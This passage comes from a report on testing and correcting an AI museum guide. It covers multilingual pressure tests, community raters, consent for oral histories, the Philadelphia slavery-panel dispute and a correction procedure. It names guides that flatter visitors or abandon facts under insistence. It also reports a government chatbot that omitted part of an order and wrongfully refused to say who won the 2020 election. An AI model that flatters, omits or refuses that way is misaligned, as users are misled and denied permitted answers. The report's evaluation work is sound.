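| User pressure | A neutral question, a question with a false premise, a visitor who keeps insisting, and a request for the revisionist account | A guide that tells visitors what they want to hear |
| Repeated runs | Five for each combination, each in a new conversation | Failures that happen only sometimes |

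This produces 20 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 3,600 narrations. Software can generate them in a few hours, but a native speaker should check each translated prompt for words like *vastuullisuus* that bias the question. The museum should decide what counts as a pass at each level of pressure before anyone sees the answers. For the insistent visitor, the test should run over several turns, because a guide may state the correct death toll at first and abandon it at the third objection.

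The tester should include a few control questions, for which the language ought to make no difference. Guey and colleagues used the invention of magnetic resonance imaging, because all its main claimants are associated with English. If a control question produces large differences between languages, the fault may lie in the translations or the judge.

A model judge can then check each narration against the specification, one fact at a time, and people can grade a random sample in every language. The sample should include both narrations the judge passed and ones it failed, because people can't find what the judge missed by grading only the failures. The tester can use these human grades to correct the failure rates. The tester should also report results for neutral questions separately from results for requests for the revisionist account, because an average over all four levels of pressure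 would depend mostly on how many hostile prompts the tester chose to write.

If money runs short, the museum should cut the number of runs per event before the number of events. Five answers about one event are likely to share the same mistakes, so another event usually adds more information than another run. The museum should keep at least two runs per event, or it can't tell whether the answers are stable.

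The museum should save every answer with its date, the model version and the guide's instructions. Whenever a supplier replaces the model or staff add documents, it can repeat a fixed set of perhaps 50 questions and compare the answers with the earlier ones. It should also write some new questions each time, so that staff don't tune the guide to the fixed set.

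## Deciding who judges and how the account is corrected

A test plan can measure how often a guide departs from its specification, but it doesn't settle who approves the specification, who hears complaints about it, or who can make the museum change an answer. Historians, source communities, the institution that owns the guide, the state and ordinary users all have some claim to these roles.

| Judge | Can assess | Cannot assess | How others could capture it |
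|---|---|---|---|
| Historians | Whether evidence supports a claim, and whether competent scholars still disagree | What an event means to the people whose past it is, or whether the guide may tell a private story | A company or ministry funds the research and picks the historians |
| Source community | Names, meanings, insults, missing details and what must stay private | Events for which it has no witness, tradition or record, and other groups' experiences | One family or faction speaks for everyone, or a sponsor chooses the spokesperson |
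| The institution | Which documents and instructions produced an answer, and how to fix it | Its own conduct | Donors object, or managers fear bad publicity |
| The state | What its own records contain, including closed files | Its own wrongdoing | A new government or a diplomatic bargain changes the verdict |
| Users | Whether an answer is clear, and what a visitor takes from it | Omissions of things they never knew | An organised campaign floods the feedback form |

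No single group on this list should judge every question. In the logging town, historians can rule on whether the cabins stood in 1922. The fishing community can rule on whether the guide may tell the flood story, since the Nara Document gives it first responsibility for that heritage. The museum can trace a bad answer to the document or instruction that caused it, but it shouldn't rule alone on complaints against itself. Visitors can identify confusing answers, though most would give a high rating to one that wrongly credits the company manager with founding the town. The state has often caused the harm in question, and its interests change, as when the World Heritage Committee softened its verdict on the Tokyo centre after Japan and South Korea repaired relations.

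### What community raters notice

The fullest account of how people judge an AI system's portrayal of their own culture is about images. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) borrow their central term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records only that an eye closed, while a thick one includes what the wink meant. Qadri and colleagues argue that most tests of cultural representation are thin because they compare an image with a reference or ask anonymous workers to score it on a fixed scale.

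The researchers worked with 37 people: 15 from India and 11 each from Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Local partners recruited them, looking for people who differed in ways that matter in each country, such as belonging to a religious minority. Participants wrote prompts from their own experience, such as one for an image of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. Each participant commented on the resulting images individually, then joined a four-hour workshop. The researchers left "good representation" undefined so that participants could say what it meant.

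The comments covered five kinds of fault. The right-hand column applies each to the invented town's guide.

| Fault | What participants noticed | Equivalent in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The Lotus Tower, a Sri Lankan landmark, had the wrong form | The guide gives the wrong year for the cabins |
| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches | The guide describes the river mouth without mentioning fishing |
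| Lack of specificity | Clothes in a picture of Pakistan looked Arab | The guide gives the community a custom that belongs to a people further up the coast |
| Incoherence | People went boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship | The guide has elders telling the flood story at an event where nobody would tell it |
| Bad connotations | Every man in a set of Pakistani pictures had a beard, which fitted a Western stereotype | The guide calls the community "simple fisherfolk" |

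Standard scores mostly detect the first fault. Qadri and colleagues didn't run such scores on the same images, so they infer what the scores would miss from how they work. The inference is reasonable because a tester can check a tower against a photograph but has no reference picture of how people behave at a gurdwara.

This kind of evaluation takes time, local partners and often translation, and its results don't transfer easily to another place. Participants sometimes couldn't explain what was wrong with an image beyond saying it had a "vibe", which gives a developer little to fix. Participants from the same country also didn't always know the same traditions. In the Pakistani workshop, one person described ten days of celebrations and egg contests for Nauroz in Skardu, and another had never heard of the holiday in Lahore or Karachi. The researchers say it is still an open question how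 to run such workshops for text.

Counting takes less work once a community has identified what to count. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of erasure. Omission leaves a culture out, and simplification reduces it to a narrow picture. According to *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), the researchers measured omission by asking models for travel recommendations for people interested in culture and counting how often each country appeared. They treated countries that appeared in fewer than 10% of recommendations as minimally represented. They measured simplification by comparing how often descriptions of cities around the world used cultural and economic themes.

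The town could do the same with a thousand saved answers. If few of them mentioned the fishing community, that would suggest omission. If nearly every mention concerned the flood and none concerned boats, wages or schools, the guide would be reducing a living community to a legend about the flood. The 10% threshold shouldn't apply here, though, because a question about when the sawmill opened gives the guide no reason to mention the river mouth.

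### Recording disagreement

Suppose ten people rate the guide's answer about the founding from 1 to 5. Four descendants of the manager give it 5, four members of the cabin families give it 4, and two people from the fishing community give it 1. The average is 3.8, which looks fairly good, but both raters from the fishing community rejected the answer. The museum should report each group's ratings separately, with the number of raters, and avoid treating two people's ratings as the view of a whole community.

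The evaluation also needs the raters' reasons. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a community-designed evaluation of AI images, has each rater write a short statement about who they are and what an image should and shouldn't include before they see any images. Writing down expectations in advance makes raters less likely to lower their standards for a polished answer. In a small town, such a statement can identify its author, so the museum should keep it private and publish only the rater's group.

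Raters should grade alone first, then discuss, then grade again, and the museum should keep both sets of grades. Discussion helped in the South Asian workshops, but a confident speaker can talk others out of a sound objection, and the first grades would keep a record of that objection.

The discussion should also establish what kind of disagreement it is. When two people describe Nauroz differently, each may lack the other's knowledge, and both descriptions can be right. Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same information. In one workshop, a participant defended pictures of Pakistani women in traditional dress as typical, while another wanted at least one of the four pictures to show a woman from "a modern society". Further facts wouldn't settle what they ought to convey. A history guide's specification should list such a disagreement as one over values or meaning,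 while a dispute about a date should go to the historians.

### When an objection should change the text

When someone objects to the account, the museum can change the text, add the objector's view with attribution, or record the objection and decline it. The choice depends on what the objection is about, and the objector's standing matters most when it concerns permission or naming.

| Objection from the town | Response | Reason |
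|---|---|---|
| "The cabins were there before 1924, and the tax rolls prove it" | Change the text | New evidence corrects a fact |
| "That isn't what our people call themselves" | Change the text | A group is the best authority on its own name |
| "You make the promise to the river sound like a superstition" | Change the loaded word, and add the community's explanation | The complaint is about tone and meaning |
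| "The manager deserves the credit because he brought the jobs" | Add the view with attribution | It is a judgement about what counts as founding |
| "Take out the fishing community, because they have no papers" | Record and decline | It would erase a well-supported part of the history |

Objections are hardest to handle when a community rejects a well-evidenced fact about itself. On 10 July 1941, during the German occupation, Polish residents of Jedwabne in north-eastern Poland burned their Jewish neighbours alive in a barn. Poland's Institute of National Remembrance investigated and concluded that Polish residents had carried out the killing at German instigation, and that at least 340 people had died. Many residents rejected the finding and blamed the Germans alone. When Poland's president apologised at a ceremony in the town in 2001, many of them stayed away.

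A guide to Jedwabne should say who killed the victims, including the part the Germans played. It can then report that many residents have denied this, and explain why the accusation hurts people who were not alive in 1941. That presents the denial as a fact about how the town remembers the killings, without offering it as a competing account of who committed them. The murdered families and their descendants are also a source community, so deferring to "the community" would in practice mean choosing the current residents over them.

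The number of dead is less certain than the identity of the killers. Investigators only partly exhumed the graves in 2001 because Jewish religious leaders objected to disturbing the dead. A guide should respect that decision, give the number as "at least 340", and explain why nobody has a more exact figure.

Experts can also be wrong about a community. In 1996, two men found a skeleton about 9,000 years old near Kennewick, Washington. Local tribes claimed the dead man as an ancestor, scientists sued to study him, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that no evidence tied him to any living Native American group. DNA results published in 2015 showed that he was more closely related to modern Native Americans than to anyone else, and the tribes buried him in 2017. A museum that rejects an objection should therefore keep it on file and note what evidence would reopen the question.

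### The right to withhold

Some people object to a story being told at all. The CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, set out what Indigenous peoples can expect from those who hold data about them: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote them to complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A museum that followed only FAIR could load every recording it owned into the guide. Under CARE, it would first ask whether the community benefits and has agreed.

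Traditional Knowledge Labels help put such decisions into practice. Local Contexts, an organisation that grew out of work by the scholars Jane Anderson and Kim Christen, provides the labels, and communities adapt their wording. A community can use a label to ask users to credit it, avoid commercial use, or share a story only in a certain season or among women. The labels work only if the museum is willing to follow them, because they are not legal licences.

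Retrieval can easily break the link between a label and the material it covers. If software splits the transcript of a labelled recording into short passages, each passage needs the label. The software should then filter out restricted passages before they reach the model, because the model may repeat any secret it receives. If a story may be told only in certain seasons, the filter can check the date.

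Consent to an interview raises a similar problem. The US Oral History Association's principles, last thoroughly revised in 2018, call for informed consent and respect a speaker's right to refuse topics or restrict access. Generative AI came into wide use only later. The woman who recorded her memories in 1986 may have signed a form allowing "research and exhibition", but she can't have pictured a machine imitating her voice. The museum should ask separately about:

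- transcribing and indexing the recording
- playing or quoting her words
- summarising them with a model
- training a model on them
- imitating her voice

If she later withdraws her permission, staff can remove the recording from the retrieval index the same day. Removing what a model learned from it in training is far harder, so permission to train on it needs the clearest explanation. If she has died, her family can advise, but relatives may want to hide something she chose to tell.

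When a visitor asks for restricted material, a refusal is the right output. A guide that told a private part of the flood story accurately would get full marks for support while breaking the agreement that let it tell the rest. Testers should therefore count refusals in two groups:

$$\text{Correct refusals} = \frac{\text{restricted questions refused}}{\text{restricted questions asked}}$$

$$\text{Wrongful refusals} = \frac{\text{open questions refused}}{\text{open questions asked}}$$

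A guide that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure and fail completely on the second. When the guide refuses to tell a story, it should say who made the decision, if they agree to be named, and shouldn't hint at what the story contains.

The right covers a people's own knowledge and a person's own testimony. It doesn't cover what someone did to others, so the timber company couldn't use the right to stop the guide from mentioning unpaid wages.

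### The slavery panels in Philadelphia

Governments also ask for changes to public history, sometimes at sites they own. George Washington and John Adams lived in the President's House in Philadelphia before the White House became the presidential residence, and Washington kept at least nine enslaved people there. In 2006 the city and the National Park Service agreed to build an exhibition on the site, and it opened in 2010. In a statement from the City of Philadelphia (2026), Mayor Cherelle Parker recalled that the coalition behind the exhibition "did not always agree, but together they reached agreement".

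In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Interior Department to ensure its sites did not "inappropriately disparage Americans past or living". On 22 January 2026 the Park Service took down the panels and turned off the videos without contacting the city, which sued the same day. The government argued that the site is federal property. The government also argued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that a court order to restore the exhibits would violate its free-speech rights and that the city had other ways to promote the history of slavery.

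Judge Cynthia Rufe ordered the Park Service to restore the site on 16 February. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *City of Philadelphia v. Burgum* quotes her ruling that the government "cannot arbitrarily decide what is true". On 18 June a federal appeals court overturned the order. In *City of Philadelphia v. Secretary U.S. Department of Interior* (Hardiman, 2026), the court held that the law requiring the city's agreement to changes covers only a five-acre block to the south. The city had given the exhibition to the Park Service and waived its property rights. The court also held that the removal was not a final "agency action", the only kind of decision the relevant statute lets judges review.

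A separate case had put changes at national parks on hold nationwide. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The last legal obstacle for the Trump administration’s own President’s House panels* (2026) reports that another appeals court lifted that hold on 2 July, and that court records listed at least 50 exhibits removed from more than 30 sites. The Park Service installed 11 new panels in Philadelphia overnight on 14–15 July.

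The city's only remaining claim is that the Park Service broke its agreements with the city. Rufe dismissed the other four claims, as the appeals court had instructed, and 6abc's *Third Circuit denies rehearing in Philadelphia's fight over President's House slavery exhibit* (2026) reported in September that the appeals court would not reconsider. Hardiman had no power to decide the remaining claim but wrote that the city's contract arguments lacked merit. On 23 November, two Philadelphia groups filed a new suit. WHYY's *Philly activists sue anew over President’s House Site slavery exhibit* (2026) reports that it accuses the government of racial discrimination.

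None of the appeal rulings decided whether the new panels are good history. WHYY's *Philadelphia asks appeals court for rare review of President’s House ruling* notes that even the city didn't ask for that in its request for a rehearing. Hardiman praised the panels as "full of historical context", but only while explaining why the January removal was not the Park Service's final decision. The Interior Department repeated the phrase when it installed them. In a footnote, Hardiman added that the Park Service's discretion is "not boundless", because a law on Underground Railroad sites requires "appropriate" educational materials. His example of a breach was material that has nothing to do with slavery, which is a very low standard.

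Comparing the texts is more useful. The new panels describe the nine enslaved people, the escapes of Ona (or Oney) Judge and the chef Hercules, and Washington's signing of the Fugitive Slave Act, although 6abc reported that the panels "do not reference slavery". One panel calls slavery an "odious and pernicious affront" to liberty. Williams and Vejpongsa (2026), in *Federal government replaces slavery exhibition at Washington's home in Philadelphia*, note that a map of slave trade routes and a timeline are gone.

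The clearest softening concerns Pennsylvania's law freeing enslaved people who stayed for six months. PhillyVoice's *Here's how new panels at the President's House differ* (2026) compares the wording. The old panel, headed "Washington's Deceit", explained that Washington rotated enslaved people to Virginia "to prevent them from claiming their freedom" and wanted to do so in secret. The new one says that he rotated them "in acknowledgement of" the law, which a reader could easily take to mean that he was obeying it. In a letter of April 1791, Washington told his secretary to use a pretext that would "deceive both them and the Public". His purpose is therefore a well-evidenced core fact, which the new wording sanitises.

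Other changes are matters of judgement. The headline "The Dirty Business of Slavery" expressed an opinion, and a government can reasonably prefer a plainer one. The new panels also say that people enslaved in the house had "a greater modicum of autonomy" than elsewhere in the South. Mijuel Johnson, who leads Black history tours, objected that an enslaved person has no self-governance. The Park Service could meet that objection by dropping the word "autonomy" and keeping the evidence that some of the enslaved people went to the theatre with tickets Washington bought.

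In hindsight, the city should not have relied on agreements that expired in 2010 or given away the exhibition. The fishing community could avoid a similar loss by keeping ownership of its recordings and licensing them to the museum for a few years at a time, with a right to withdraw them if the guide's account changes without the community's consent.

### What a government chatbot left out

A government that runs a chatbot can change its account of the past without taking down a panel. The US government launched one on America.gov on 29 September 2026, using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models. A week later, the journalist Adam Schrader asked it about 40 questions on the arts, saved the answers as screenshots and repeated several questions after midnight. In *Trump's A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies' words*, Schrader (2026) reports that the chatbot described Trump's July order on the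 Smithsonian Institution mainly as a directive about signs on pavements.

The order provides for signs, but its opening section, in the Federal Register (2026), contains a finding that the Smithsonian's leaders "cannot be trusted to tell America's story with honesty and gratitude". Under the next section, senior officials must use every available authority, including funding conditions, to correct the institution. Schrader found that the chatbot omitted the finding about the leaders. An answer limited to signs would be faithful to one section but leave out why the president issued the order.

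People disagree about whether the order is justified. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as a way to reestablish truth in the nation's history, after a government report on the National Museum of American History. The American Historical Association (2026) supports an independent Smithsonian, which was already reviewing its own content at its board's request. The chatbot could report what the order contains without settling this disagreement.

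When Schrader asked which artworks the Smithsonian had removed or altered under political pressure, the chatbot replied that it could not verify an official Smithsonian list. By that standard, pressure on a museum counts only if the museum itself publishes a finding about it. The chatbot did better on other questions, rejecting three false premises that Schrader had planted and accurately reporting the history of an arts agency's budget. Forty questions from one journalist can't establish a failure rate, and the answers don't show whether an instruction, the choice of sources or the models caused the omission.

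The chatbot had also changed within hours of its launch. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that some users got answers and others got refusals. The winner is public knowledge, so the refusals were wrongful. In Philadelphia, volunteers photographed the old panels, so anyone can compare them with the new ones. A chatbot's operator has to keep the record of its past answers, because the public cannot capture them all.

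### A correction procedure

A museum can set up a workable procedure before it launches its guide. The deadlines here are suggestions, and a small museum could set longer ones.

1. **Name an owner.** One member of staff, whose name and contact details visitors can find, is responsible for the guide's answers and can switch off a topic without asking the supplier.
2. **Take the complaint.** People can complain in person, by phone or online, in any language the guide speaks. Staff save the exchange and reply within two working days.
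3. **Stop urgent harm.** If the guide has revealed restricted material or accused the wrong person of a crime, the owner blocks the topic within 24 hours and investigates afterwards.
4. **Send it to the right judge.** Historians get disputes about evidence. The source community decides on permission and its own name. A complaint about values goes to a small panel that includes people from each affected group and someone from outside the museum.
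5. **Decide and explain.** Staff correct a simple factual error within ten working days, and the panel rules on harder complaints within sixty. The objector gets written reasons and can appeal once to a reviewer whom the museum doesn't employ.
6. **Publish the result.** A public log gives the old wording, the new wording, the evidence and the reason, and includes the objections that the museum declined. For restricted material, it records only that the museum removed something at the community's request.
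7. **Retest.** Staff ask the original question again, rephrase it, and try it in every language, with several runs of each.

Retesting matters because a correction may not change the guide's answer. If staff add the 1922 tax rolls to the guide's documents, the search may still rank the incorporation papers above them, or the model may repeat what it learned from a web page in training. Staff then have to find out which happened, and may need to change the search settings or write the answer themselves.

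For every corrected error, staff should add a question to the fixed set they repeat after each update and after any edit to the guide's instructions. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available while staff test the new one. If a corrected error comes back, the owner can keep the old version running or replace the guide's answer on that topic with staff-written text until the new version passes.

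The makers of general chatbots can't convene a panel for every town, but they can publish a contact for historical errors, log their corrections, and keep questions about those errors in their own tests. A local museum or community that finds a mistake could then send its evidence to that contact and check after the next update whether the mistake had returned.
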